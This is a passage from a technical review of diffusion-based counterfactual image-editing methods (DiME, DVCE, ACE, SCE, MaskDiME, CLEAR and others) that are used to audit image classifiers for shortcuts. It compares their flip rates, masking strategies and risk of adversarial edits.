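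The approximation did little harm on faces. FastDiME flipped 99.0% of smile predictions and 98.6% of age predictions, compared with 97.2% and 99.0% for DiME, although its images were slightly less realistic by the standard statistical measure. Weng and colleagues also used a pacemaker classifier to guide the removal of pacemakers from chest X-rays. FastDiME without its mask changed that classifier's confidence by 0.75 on average, compared with 0.80 for DiME, and both methods changed the pixels by nearly the same amount. The early estimates are blurred, but Weng and colleagues argue that this matters less for localised shortcuts. A shortcut made of fine texture could be a harder case.

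### Running time

Weng and colleagues timed the smile edits for 1,000 faces on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes, GMD 1 hour and 46 minutes, and FastDiME 46 minutes, or 36 minutes without its mask. DiME's computation grows with the square of the number of steps, because each step requires running through all the remaining ones, while FastDiME's grows linearly. GMD needed about 2.6 times as much memory as FastDiME because it backpropagates through the network.

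Auditing 50,000 images on that card would take about 25 days with DiME and about a day and a half with FastDiME. FastDiME's speed makes it feasible to repeat edits with different random draws.

Newer methods are faster still. *MaskDiME* (2026) keeps the general scheme, needs no extra training and uses the classifier's gradients to choose which regions each update changes. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that *FiRe* makes 1,000 smile edits in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as *MaskDiME*.

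FiRe noises the photograph once and then repeatedly adjusts the noisy image at that same noise level, rather than descending through the levels. A separate generator, trained to predict a clean image in one call, produces the image that the classifier evaluates, and FiRe backpropagates the classifier's gradient through that generator. Zeng and colleagues argue that ordinary one-step estimates are lower in quality and can make the gradients unstable. FiRe reduces the guidance as the target probability approaches a chosen threshold and stops once the probability reaches it. The audited classifier stays fixed, so the method works for an existing classifier if a suitable generator is available.

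### One setting for many images

The strength of the push is hard to choose because raw gradients differ greatly in size, so a gradient weight that suits one photograph can destroy another or leave it unchanged. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the target probability p, its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. This factor falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as p rises from 1% to 99%, so the push may be strong at first and almost vanish later. Classifiers also differ in how steeply their scores change with the image.

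DVCE removes these differences by dividing each gradient by its own length:

push = 0.1 · g_class / ‖g_class‖ − 0.15 · g_dist / ‖g_dist‖

new mean = μ(x_t) + s · ‖μ(x_t)‖ · push

Here g_class is the gradient of the logarithm of the target probability, and g_dist is the gradient of the distance from the original. The double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. If g_class has a length of 0.02 for one photograph and 5 for another, a fixed weight would push the second 250 times as hard. Dividing each gradient by its length makes both lengths 1. The factor ‖μ(x_t)‖ scales the push to the size of the image's values, so the weights 0.1 and 0.15 have much the same effect for every image and classifier.

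The two weights also encourage local edits. DVCE measures distance by absolute pixel differences, whose gradient has roughly the same size at every changed pixel. If we ignore the effect of backpropagation, the classifier term outweighs an opposing distance term only at pixels where the classifier's gradient is more than 1.5 times its typical (root-mean-square) size.

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion, an editing method that applies fixed weights to unnormalised gradients, which they adapted to this task. They tried six combinations of Blended Diffusion's weights on three photographs, and each photograph did best with a different combination. For the edit from weasel to guinea pig, the target probability ranged from 5% to 97% depending on the weights. DVCE reached at least 99% on all three photographs with a single setting. In a larger test, DVCE averaged a target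 probability of 93.2%, against 82.5% for Blended Diffusion, and changed the pixels about a third as much.

Because DVCE normalises the gradient, it applies a full-sized push even when the target probability is already 99% and the raw gradient is small. This produces confident predictions, but the edit may include changes that weren't needed to flip the prediction. FiRe's shrinking push is better suited to finding the smallest sufficient edit.

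Normalisation also does not correct a gradient that points in an unhelpful direction. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) used an ordinary classifier trained on clean images for guidance and found that the loss could be low even when the image did not show the target class. The comparison with Blended Diffusion used a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. For ordinary classifiers, DVCE needs a second classifier with this adversarial training to correct the gradient's direction.

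### Moving the classifier into training

Two methods from 2026 build a classifier into the training of the generator. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn images of one class into images of another without passing through noise. It first sorts the training images by the audited classifier's predictions. It then pairs each image in the source class with the most similar image in a random batch from the target class, as measured by a pretrained encoder. The network learns the direction from the first image to the second at points along the straight line between them. A second loss penalises the network if, after a small further step, the audited classifier does not assign the image to the target class.

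The network edits a photograph by following the learned direction in 40 small steps, without classifier gradients. CounterFlow flipped 100% of predictions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. FastDiME flipped 16% and needed about 900 times as much computation. It flipped 99% on faces, so its low rate on CIFAR-10 may be due more to the borrowed diffusion model, which was trained on other natural images, than to its use of gradients.

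CounterFlow can audit an existing classifier because it never changes the classifier's weights. But each new classifier requires training a new network, which took 400,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Sevellec and colleagues have tested the method only on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

Classifier fidelity, or how far an edit reflects the audited classifier's own cues, is a greater concern. Without the classifier loss, CounterFlow still flipped 68.9% of predictions by making images look like typical members of the target class. If patients with heart disease often have pacemakers, such a network could learn to remove the pacemaker even if the classifier ignores it. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the prediction flips early along the path and the image keeps changing, so the later changes are not evidence of what was needed to flip the prediction.

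Sevellec and colleagues also replaced the audited classifier with a deliberately impaired version, lowering its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. The flip rate stayed at 100% and the measures of image quality barely changed. They consider this a strength because the method does not need an accurate classifier. However, the result does not show whether the edits would differ between two classifiers that use different cues, which matters for an audit.

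In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build a concept classifier into the diffusion network itself. In their method, C-VCE, the middle of the network predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest uses them to predict the noise. Training combines the usual noise loss with a loss for predicting the dataset's attribute labels. The user edits an image by overwriting one attribute, and classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect.

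C-VCE's edits, like those from a text prompt, reflect what the generator learned. C-VCE therefore cannot explain an existing classifier the way DiME does, and is better suited to editing attributes. Its flip rate, measured with an outside classifier, was 97.9%, compared with 99.8% for a latent-diffusion version of DVCE, but it changed the pixels about 31% less.

Even for attribute edits, the generator's training data limits which tests are possible. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a rare combination in their dataset. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% of cases, and the version of DVCE they tested succeeded in 74.8%, though with visible artefacts. They present C-VCE's result as evidence that it respects the correlations in the data. But an auditor who suspects that a classifier uses beards to recognise men needs images of women with beards, because testing for a shortcut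 requires separating two things that usually occur together.

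## Getting visible changes instead of adversarial noise

A normalised push gives high target probabilities, but with an ordinary classifier the edited photograph may look unchanged. Augustin and colleagues found this with a Swin Transformer, a widely used image classifier with no special defence against adversarial examples. An edit meant to turn a ladybug into a weevil raised the weevil probability to 99% but hardly changed the photograph. A second edit, meant to turn a ringlet butterfly into a monarch, also changed the photograph very little and raised the monarch probability to only 47%.

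DVCE classifies the denoised estimate, so noisy input does not explain the failure. The diffusion model doesn't block every adversarial pattern. Late in the process little noise remains, so the network removes little, and a faint pattern added by the guidance can survive into the finished image. Even restricting the search to realistic images may not be enough. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's score also fluctuates erratically among such images, so the search can still find a meaningless change that flips the prediction.

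The remedies for adversarial noise filter the classifier's raw gradient or replace it, and most of them add a second model. This makes it harder to tell whether an edit is faithful to the audited classifier. If a pacemaker disappears from an edited X-ray, the cause could be the audited classifier, the second model, the class name in a prompt or the generator.

### Projecting a robust classifier's gradient

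The gradients of robust classifiers tend to show recognizable features. Developers train these classifiers on images that an attack has altered to cause errors, which teaches the network to ignore faint patterns. This training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the classifier an auditor has to examine is rarely robust. DVCE therefore uses a separate, robust classifier as a helper.

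At each step, DVCE computes two gradients of the logarithm of the target probability: v from the audited classifier and w from the helper. If the angle between them is at most 30°, it uses w. Otherwise it uses

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

result = (u · w) u

Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v, and u · w is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching components. The directions within 30° of v form a cone, and u is the direction on its edge nearest to w.

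Suppose there are only two pixels, with v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). Then u = (0.87, 0.50), u · w = 0.50, and the result is about (0.43, 0.25). DVCE then scales this to length 1, so the push points along (0.87, 0.50). With this projection, the monarch probability rose from 47% to 98%. The weevil probability stayed at 99%, but this time the photograph visibly changed. Computing the extra gradient raises the time for six edits from three minutes to five.

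The formula Augustin and colleagues print does not guarantee that a small step along the result raises the audited classifier's score, although they state that it always does. The vector u is always within 30° of v, but u · w is negative when w is more than 90° from u, which happens when w is more than 120° from v. For w = (−0.87, 0.50), which is 150° from v, u · w is −0.5 and the result is (−0.43, −0.25). A step along this result lowers the audited score, and scaling the result to length 1 makes that step full-sized. The point of the cone nearest to such a w is the tip, the zero vector, so a true projection would omit the classifier term at that step.

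### How much comes from the helper

The faulty case is probably rare, since most pairs of gradients seem to be closer to a right angle. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angles while DVCE edited 100 images and found that 97.73% were larger than 60°. They point out that two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions (196,608 for these images).

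This creates a different problem, because the visible features may come mainly from the helper. At any angle between 30° and 120°, the scaled push is exactly u, with a component of 0.87 along the audited gradient and 0.50 at right angles to it, in a direction the helper supplies. Although the larger component is along the audited gradient, that gradient hardly changed the ladybug when used on its own.

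Augustin and colleagues' test of different cone angles supports this suspicion. Cones of 15° or less often produced no features of the target class, while cones of 30° or more produced them in every image shown. The features therefore appeared as the helper's component grew, from 0.26 at 15° to 0.50 at 30°. Farid and colleagues ran DVCE with the helper but without the audited classifier, and the edits looked much the same. They conclude that an auditor cannot attribute DVCE's changes solely to the audited classifier. They judged only a few examples by eye, but running the helper alone is the right control.

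There is also evidence that the audited classifier influences the edits somewhat. Augustin and colleagues kept the helper and the random draw fixed and edited the same photographs for three ordinary classifiers: the Swin Transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet. The edits differed, for example in the roofs and towers added to turn a building into a church or a stupa. Only the audited classifier had changed, so it must have caused the differences. The differences are small, and Augustin and colleagues advise readers to zoom in to see them. A feature that appears in all three edits could still come from the helper.

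Better evidence comes from a shortcut in the helper, the robust classifier. When Augustin and colleagues used DVCE to explain this classifier, edits towards "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, added text to the image. The text did not appear when the same classifier served as the helper for the Swin Transformer and the ConvNeXt, so evidently not all of the helper's features carry over into the edit.

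Augustin and colleagues also tried three helpers with each of the three ordinary classifiers. Changing the helper altered the edits only slightly, about as much as changing the random draw did. This suggests that the choice of helper matters little, but helpers could still contribute a lot to the edits, since similarly trained helpers may have learned the same features.

Like CounterFlow's network, a helper trained on the hospital's X-rays could remove a pacemaker that the audited classifier ignores. The auditor should repeat each edit with the helper alone and be suspicious of any change that appears in both versions.

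### Attacking through a denoising filter

ACE needs no helper classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues run an ordinary adversarial attack, but place a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. The attack minimises

L(F(x′), c) + λ · d(x′, x)

which is the general objective with one change: the classifier evaluates F(x′) instead of x′. The filter F noises the image to a shallow depth and denoises it again. The attack has five steps:

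1. Start with x′ equal to the photograph.
2. Noise x′ to step 5 of 50 and denoise it in five steps.
3. Compute the classifier's loss on the filtered image and add the distance penalty.
4. Backpropagate through the classifier and all five denoising steps to find how each pixel of x′ affects the total.
5. Adjust x′ slightly to lower the total, and repeat from step 2, for 50 rounds in all.

An inpainting step then restores regions that changed little.

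The filter hides faint patterns from the classifier. On a linear schedule, a_t is about 0.9 at this depth, so the noise has a typical size of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. The perturbations that made a classifier label photographs as ostriches had an average size of 0.013 on that scale, roughly 1/25 the size of the noise. A perturbation that small and fine is unlikely to survive, so the attack has to make a more substantial change.

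ACE flipped at least 95% of predictions on the datasets in Jeanneret and colleagues' main comparison. Its smile edits changed an average of 2.94 facial attributes, measured with a separate network, compared with 3.72 for DiME. Jeanneret and colleagues write that ACE beats DiME on every measure for these faces, but in age edits this version of ACE changed slightly more attributes than DiME did, 3.20 compared with 3.13.

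ACE is more faithful to the audited classifier than DVCE in one respect, because all its classifier gradients come from that classifier and the diffusion model receives no class name. The diffusion model still determines which patterns survive denoising. The main risk is that the edit remains adversarial. Because ACE backpropagates through the diffusion model, the attack can find patterns that survive denoising but mean nothing to a person.

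### Keeping the gradient where the text agrees

Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, uses the diffusion model to identify which parts of the gradient are meaningful. It works with a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion and a prompt that names the target class, for example "a photo of a rose". The text direction is the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, which classifier-free guidance amplifies.

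LDCE compares the text direction with the audited classifier's gradient separately at each location of the latent. It keeps the gradient where the angle between them is below a threshold of 45° to 55°, depending on the dataset, and sets it to zero elsewhere. For example, if the classifier's gradient is (1, 0) and the text direction is (0.8, 0.6), the angle is 37° and LDCE keeps the gradient. At another location with the same gradient but a text direction of (−0.6, 0.8), the angle is 127°, so LDCE sets the gradient to zero. LDCE then normalises the remaining gradient and adds a distance term, much as DVCE does.

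The filter is not very strict. Stable Diffusion uses only four numbers per location, and two random directions in four dimensions are less than 50° apart about 12% of the time, so a random gradient would pass at about one location in eight.

The text direction only selects which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep and is never added to the gradient, so the prompt cannot directly draw a rose. However, it can hide a shortcut. Suppose the hospital's classifier relies on pacemakers, but the generator's training captions never linked pacemakers with heart disease. With the prompt "a healthy chest X-ray", the text direction would not point towards removing the pacemaker. LDCE would then delete most of the classifier's gradient at the pacemaker, and the edit might show only a smaller heart. This is a serious weakness in an audit because the most important cues may be ones that nobody would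 associate with the class name.

Without the filter, LDCE flipped 98.4% of predictions on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes. With the filter, it flipped 84.4%, or 83.1% in a version that uses class labels instead of text. Some of the lost flips were presumably adversarial, but others may have depended on real cues that the generator did not associate with the class.

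Farid and colleagues checked some of their edits against new photographs. When they edited misclassified images of young bald eagles towards the correct class, the birds gained the white heads of adults. They then collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. This shows that the classifier has trouble with young eagles, but not that the missing white head is the cause, because young birds also differ from adults in other plumage.

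### Pruning the gradient with a heat map

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECED, a method that chooses where to edit before the attack starts. It makes a heat map of the regions that support the classifier's original prediction and keeps those above a threshold. It then attacks the latent repeatedly, setting the gradient to zero outside those regions. Before each update, Stable Diffusion noises the latent to step 5 of 50 and denoises it with a prompt for the target class.

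Luu and colleagues prove that the angle between the pruned gradient and the full one is always less than 90°, unless the mask removes everything. For example, if the full gradient is (3, 4) and the mask keeps only the first component, the pruned gradient is (3, 0). The cosine of the angle is the ratio of their lengths, 3/5, so the angle is about 53°. A small enough descent step using the pruned gradient therefore still lowers the loss, but the proof does not guarantee that the prediction will flip. In a test on 100 images, all predictions flipped at a threshold of 0.5, but only 95% did at 0.7, where the editable region is smaller.

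The proof also doesn't show that the change will be visible, since an attack can be hard to see even in a small region. Luu and colleagues argue that pruning helps because the attack then needs more rounds, which concentrate more change in the region. ECED flipped 98.5% of predictions between zebras and sorrel horses, compared with 81% for the better version of ACE and 83% for DVCE. The DVCE figure is only roughly comparable because it comes from a different audited classifier.

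Luu and colleagues designed ECED to avoid robust helpers, which they say can obscure the audited classifier's contribution. But ECED gives the prompt a more direct role than LDCE does. In one example, a cougar cub's face gained black stripes and spots when the target was "cheetah". The audited classifier may use such markings, but Stable Diffusion would tend to draw them for the word "cheetah" anyway. Running ECED with the prompt but without the classifier's gradient would show how much the prompt contributes.

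As a check, Luu and colleagues made heat maps of some edited images and found that the maps highlighted the new features. This is weak support, because they had used the same heat-map method to choose where to edit. The mask is also based on the original class, so it may exclude parts of the photograph that matter for the target class, and ECED cannot add features there.

### Guidance from a smoothed copy

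In 1993, two researchers set out requirements for explanations in expert systems. Bender and colleagues adapt three of them to edited images. Fidelity means the edit is plausible and the classifier responds to it robustly. Understandability means only a few meaningful features change. Sufficiency means the auditor gets several different edits, because a classifier may use several cues.

Their method, SCE, has a component for each requirement. For fidelity, it replaces the audited classifier's gradient with that of a smoothed copy, a new network trained through distillation to reproduce the classifier's predictions. The training data includes adversarial examples, blends of two images, and labels that are never completely certain. The copy's activation functions have no abrupt changes in slope, except for a mild bend at zero in one of them. These choices are meant to make the score vary gradually,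 so that the gradient follows broad trends.

SCE then works much like ACE, moving the image along the copy's gradient after noising and denoising. For understandability, it resets small changes in every round. For sufficiency, it blocks changes it made in an earlier edit of the same photograph. The search ends when the audited classifier, not the copy, changes its prediction.

Bender and colleagues tested the method's parts on synthetic images of a small square on a plain background. The complete method flipped every prediction. Without the smoothed copy of the classifier, it flipped only 2%, so the audited classifier's own gradient was almost useless for the search on these images. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and more than half of those flips were adversarial by the measure described next.

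### Counting adversarial flips

To measure adversarial flips, Bender and colleagues train another copy of the audited classifier from different random starting weights. An adversarial pattern usually exploits details of one network's weights, so it should often fail on the copy. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful edits that also flip the copy's prediction:

non-adversarial rate = edits that flip both / edits that flip the audited classifier

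If 50 of 100 edits flip the audited classifier and 40 of those also flip the copy, the flip rate is 50% and the non-adversarial rate is 80%.

The table gives the flip rate first and the non-adversarial rate second, both in percent. For the last two rows, the experimenters planted a shortcut in the training data.

| Classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
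| Blond hair | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
| Tumour tissue, linked to hospital | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

A method can have a high flip rate even when many of its edits are adversarial. DiME flipped 89% of predictions for the classifier with the copyright tag, but only about one in eight of those flips carried over to the copy. The usual smile test doesn't reveal this problem, because all four methods do fairly well on it, and ACE did better than SCE on both measures.

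However, the measure favours SCE. SCE uses one distilled copy of the audited classifier to guide its edits, and the measure uses a second to evaluate them, so the two copies may share biases that the classifier itself lacks. The measure will also wrongly count an edit as adversarial if the edit changes a fine texture that the classifier relies on but the second copy did not learn.

ACE's results on hair colour vary between classifiers. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), which proposes a method without classifier gradients, warns that approaches like ACE often produce adversarial noise or change several features at once. For a blond-hair classifier trained on data that linked hair colour to gender, it reports a non-adversarial flip rate of 26.5% for ACE and 92.0% for SCE. These rates are shares of all attempts, so the remaining 73.5% for ACE includes edits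 that flipped nothing as well as adversarial ones. In the table above, 80% of ACE's successful blond-hair edits carried over to the copy, but only about half of the attempts succeeded, so the rate as a share of all attempts would be 41%. ACE clearly struggles with hair colour, but these figures do not show that most of its successful edits are adversarial.

### Smoothing without a second classifier

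Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, combine the smoothed copy with Stable Diffusion 3, so that an auditor of ordinary photographs does not have to train a generator. They take the gradient at the denoised estimate, as FastDiME does. On a blond-hair classifier, they compared several sources for the gradient while keeping the rest of the method the same:

| Source of the gradient | Non-adversarial rate |
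|---|---|
| Audited classifier | 44.4% |
| Audited classifier, averaged over noisy copies of the image | 80.0% |
| Smoothed copy of the classifier | 86.7% |

The middle row matters most for classifier fidelity because SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, achieves most of the improvement using only the audited classifier. The judge in this test was trained in much the same way as the smoothed copy, so the copy's remaining advantage of 6.7 percentage points may partly reflect that similarity. However, SmoothGrad needs several gradients per step, and it flipped the judge's prediction for fewer photographs overall, 56% against 72%.

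A smoothed copy should still be a safer helper than DVCE's robust classifier, because it learns from the audited classifier's predictions rather than the dataset's labels. But it could match those predictions while using different cues. In the dataset of stars and moons, shape and location always occurred together, so a copy that uses shape could reproduce every prediction of a classifier that uses location. Likewise, if nearly all the hospital's patients with heart disease have pacemakers, a copy could learn to rely on pacemakers even if the audited classifier uses only the heart. A second copy might also rely on pacemakers, so a high non-adversarial rate would not rule out this error. SCE gives some protection by requiring the audited classifier's own prediction to flip, but an edit that changes both the heart and the pacemaker would pass.

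The generator can also add features to an edit. When Zeid and Bender edited high-resolution portraits for a blond-hair classifier, the edits also changed eye colour. They interpret blue eyes as a cue the classifier had learned, because blue eyes and blond hair often occur together in the data. But the generator, Stable Diffusion 3, was probably trained on images with the same combination, so it could have added the blue eyes without any influence from the classifier. Changing only the eye colour and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes would help separate the two explanations.

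## Confining the edit to part of the image

If an edit changes both hair and eye colour, the auditor needs a further test to learn which change moved the prediction. In a worse case from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2025), an existing method edited a photograph of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another songbird. The edit altered the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any one or combination of these four changes could have flipped the prediction, so there are 15 possible explanations. A viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will probably credit the feathers and overlook the caption.

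Several methods therefore use a mask, an array that is 1 where the edit may change the image and 0 where the original must stay. They differ in when they make the mask and what determines its position.

### Masking after the edit

ACE makes its mask after the attack. At each pixel, it sums the absolute differences between the edited and original images across the colour channels, then divides these sums by the largest one. It spreads each value over a 15-by-15-pixel square and sets the mask m to 1 wherever the result exceeds a threshold, which is 0.15 for most of the face edits.

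Simply pasting the masked part into the original could leave visible seams, so ACE uses RePaint, a method that regenerates part of an image to fit its surroundings. ACE noises the edited image to step 5 of 50 and forms a collage before each denoising step:

collage = m · x_t + (1 − m) · (original noised to step t)

Confining the edit to part of the image restores details, such as hair, that ACE's denoising altered. In a test by Jeanneret and colleagues, it reduced the average number of facial attributes changed by smile edits from 3.48 to 2.94.

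The audited classifier does not guide this last stage, so the prediction can flip back. When Weng and colleagues added RePaint to FastDiME's unmasked edits of 4,000 faces, the flip rate fell from 99.8% to 64.0% for smiles and from 99.7% to 54.0% for age. But Jeanneret and colleagues found almost no change with ACE's own edits (99.82% before and 99.86% after for smiles).

The likely reason is that ACE's attack already passes every candidate image through the same five denoising steps, so it favours changes that survive them. FastDiME's edits were not selected for this. Jeanneret and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they denoised ACE's smile edits with a different number of steps than the attack used. The flip rate was 93.4%, compared with almost 100% when the numbers matched. An auditor should check the prediction again after any such clean-up.

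### Masking during denoising

FastDiME moves the mask into the guided process, so the classifier can correct whatever the mask undoes. At each step it compares the denoised estimate with the original photograph x_0. The mask M_t is 1 where the difference, again divided by its largest value, exceeds 0.15, plus a margin. FastDiME then makes two replacements:

x_t′ = M_t · x_t + (1 − M_t) · (original noised to step t)

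estimate′ = M_t · estimate + (1 − M_t) · x_0

The first restores the surroundings in the noisy image. The second restores them in the clean image that the classifier evaluates.

The mask needs a warm-up period because early denoised estimates are blurred. A blurred face differs from a sharp one along every edge, so an early mask would cover much of the image. Weng and colleagues start masking halfway through, at step 30 for an edit that begins at step 60. Masking from the beginning left the flip rate at about 99% but made the faces less realistic.

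When Weng and colleagues removed pacemakers from chest X-rays, the mask lowered the average pixel change from 0.108 to 0.090, while the guiding classifier's confidence changed by about as much as without it. The average pixel change depends heavily on the margin. It was 0.048 with squares of 5 pixels and 0.105 with squares of 55 pixels, almost the same as with no mask. A variant called FastDiME-2+ runs the process twice and keeps the first run's mask fixed during the second.

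ACE and FastDiME place the mask where the pixels changed most, whatever the reason. If denoising redraws the hair strongly enough, the mask includes the hair. *MaskDiME* mapped the updates during a smile edit and found that a pixel-difference mask had almost the same effect as no mask.

### Masking by the classifier's gradient

MaskDiME chooses the editable pixels by how strongly they affect the classifier. At each step it computes the gradient of the classification loss at the current clean image and averages the absolute values over the colour channels. It keeps the top 5% of pixels for smile edits on faces and the top 10% for all other edits, plus a small margin. Guided denoising changes only these pixels, and the rest come from the noised original. The mask can move between steps, and a pixel that leaves it returns to its original value, so the finished image differs from the original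 only inside the last mask.

A second, smaller mask applies to the clean image that the classifier evaluates. It usually keeps the half of the selected pixels with the largest gradients. With a single mask, the clean image soon resembled the target class, the classifier's gradient shrank, and the terms that pull the edit back towards the original dominated. The second mask counteracts this by leaving more of the original in the clean image.

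In a comparison of smile edits at the same guidance strength, MaskDiME flipped every prediction even without a mask, but changed an average of 5.71 facial attributes. A fixed mask reduced this to 2.98, and the moving masks reduced it to 2.78. Most of the reduction came from having a mask at all, although the moving masks also made the images considerably more realistic.

MaskDiME ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME, its baseline, and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. It was tested on five datasets: celebrity faces (CelebA and the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ), street scenes for automated driving (BDD100K and BDD-OIA), and pairs of similar animals from ImageNet. The flip rate was at least 99.4% on all five.

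The mask's accuracy depends on the gradient. According to the paper, noisy gradients can misplace the mask when a classifier has many classes, as on ImageNet. A large gradient also marks pixels where a tiny change would alter the score, and in an ordinary classifier some of that sensitivity is adversarial.

### Fixing the region in advance

Sobieski and colleagues choose the region before the edit begins and keep it fixed. Their method, RCSB, uses an inpainting model to fill it, trained on pairs of images, one complete and one with a hole. The region starts as a mixture of its original content and noise, for example 40% content and 60% noise, and becomes a clean image over 100 steps. At each step, the audited classifier evaluates the denoised estimate, and its gradient pushes the filling towards the target class. RCSB needs no distance penalty because the surroundings stay fixed and the starting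 mixture preserves some of the region's content.

To choose the region, a program can divide a heat map into small squares and select the highest-scoring ones, a segmentation model can outline an object named in words, or the auditor can draw the region by hand.

Confining the edit to one region tests the hypothesis that changing that region alone can flip the prediction. For the hospital's classifier, the auditor would draw a region around the pacemaker and set the target class to "no heart disease". If the prediction flips, the cause must lie inside the region, because every pixel outside it is unchanged. The auditor also has to name the suspected cue before the edit, which leaves less room to pick a convenient explanation afterwards.

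If editing one region changes the classifier's prediction, editing a different region may change it too. In one of Sobieski and colleagues' examples, editing either a cat's paws or its snout was enough to change the prediction to "tiger". In another, editing one of several cucumbers changed the prediction to "zucchini".

Positive answers are also very common. The table gives flip rates in percent for three pairs of animals. The first two rows use the same guidance settings, and so do the last two.

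| Region | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% of the image by heat map | 97.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random shapes covering 10–20% | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Top 10% by heat map | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10%, ignoring the heat-map scores of the top 60% of pixels | 77.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 |

Random regions flipped the prediction almost as often as regions chosen for their importance. Some of those flips are legitimate, since the random regions often overlapped the animal, where most of the visible changes occurred. But a flip alone is weak evidence that the classifier normally relies on the region, because the classifier's gradient can fill it with whatever raises the target score, including features absent from the photograph.

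Some of the changes may be adversarial. With the settings in the third row, RCSB flipped only 36.2% of zebra and horse predictions for a robust version of the classifier. Sobieski and colleagues attribute this to not having tuned the settings for that classifier, but adversarial changes would also flip fewer predictions on a robust classifier.

The auditor therefore needs to compare the region with others of the same size. Suppose editing the pacemaker region flips 95% of predictions. If editing equally large regions over the shoulder flips 90%, the auditor has learned almost nothing, but if it flips 15%, the pacemaker region clearly matters. Filling the region without guidance from the classifier would also help, because the fill then shows what usually appears there, and any change in the prediction reflects the loss of the original content. The region's outline matters too, because including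 the pacemaker's wires lets the diffusion model repaint part of the heart.

Sobieski and colleagues warn that edits confined to one region can make people overconfident. A new red eye on a bird, for example, might flip the prediction only in combination with features already in the photograph. In their user study, 13 of 15 participants found region-constrained edits more useful than ordinary ones for understanding the classifier, but the study measured preference, and participants could have preferred a misleading explanation. The inpainting model's results also deteriorate when the region exceeds about 40–45% of the image, so an auditor could not use it to replace the whole background of most photographs.

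### Keeping the original pixels in a latent model

Latent models are fast, but their encoder and decoder slightly alter the whole image, even outside the mask. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a latent flow model that starts from a mixture of 60% image and 40% noise and takes 20 steps.

At each step, CLEAR makes a heat map for the target class and keeps the highest-scoring 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. It then keeps only the largest connected area of these pixels and adds a margin to form a mask. The classifier guides the edit only inside this mask. At the end, CLEAR pastes the original pixels back everywhere outside the final mask.

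When the push opposes the flow model's velocity v, CLEAR also weakens the part of the push along v and leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the push is (−0.30, 0.95). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.30, so CLEAR removes 0.30 / 0.5 = 60% of the opposing part, which leaves (−0.12, 0.95). On smile edits, removing the whole opposing part lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. Keeping all of it gave a flip rate of 99.7% but raised the number of attributes changed from 1.30 to 2.16.

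The flip rate also depended on the mask. It fell to 93.7% when Zeng and colleagues kept the first mask throughout, and to 88.0% when they reduced the share of selected pixels from 5% to 3%. CLEAR ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. It preserves the pixels outside the mask exactly because of the pasting, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that exact preservation doesn't show that the mask covers the right area.

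### Closeness and flip rates on the same faces

All these methods have been tested on CelebA-HQ. "Similarity" is how alike the original and edited faces are according to a face-recognition network, with 1 for identical faces. "Attributes" is the average number of facial attributes changed, and flip rates are in percent. The FastDiME figures are for FastDiME-2+, which Sobieski and colleagues ran themselves.

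| Method | Smile: similarity | Attributes | Flip rate | Age: similarity | Attributes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (no mask) | 0.67 | 2.63 | 97.0 | 0.66 | 2.10 | 97.0 |
| ACE | 0.89 | 1.56 | 95.0 | 0.81 | 1.53 | 95.0 |
| FastDiME | 0.87 | 1.43 | 87.1 | 0.81 | 3.15 | 92.6 |
| RCSB | 0.93 | 1.22 | 98.9 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 99.4 |
| MaskDiME | 0.94 | 1.41 | 99.4 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 99.6 |
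| CLEAR | 0.94 | 1.30 | 99.6 | 0.91 | 1.38 | 100.0 |

The masked edits stay much closer to the original image than DiME's do, and the three newest methods still flip the classifier's prediction at least as often. But a method that copies most of its pixels from the original will score well on similarity wherever it puts the mask. The table doesn't show which method finds the cues the classifier uses.

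### Shortcuts that a mask can hide

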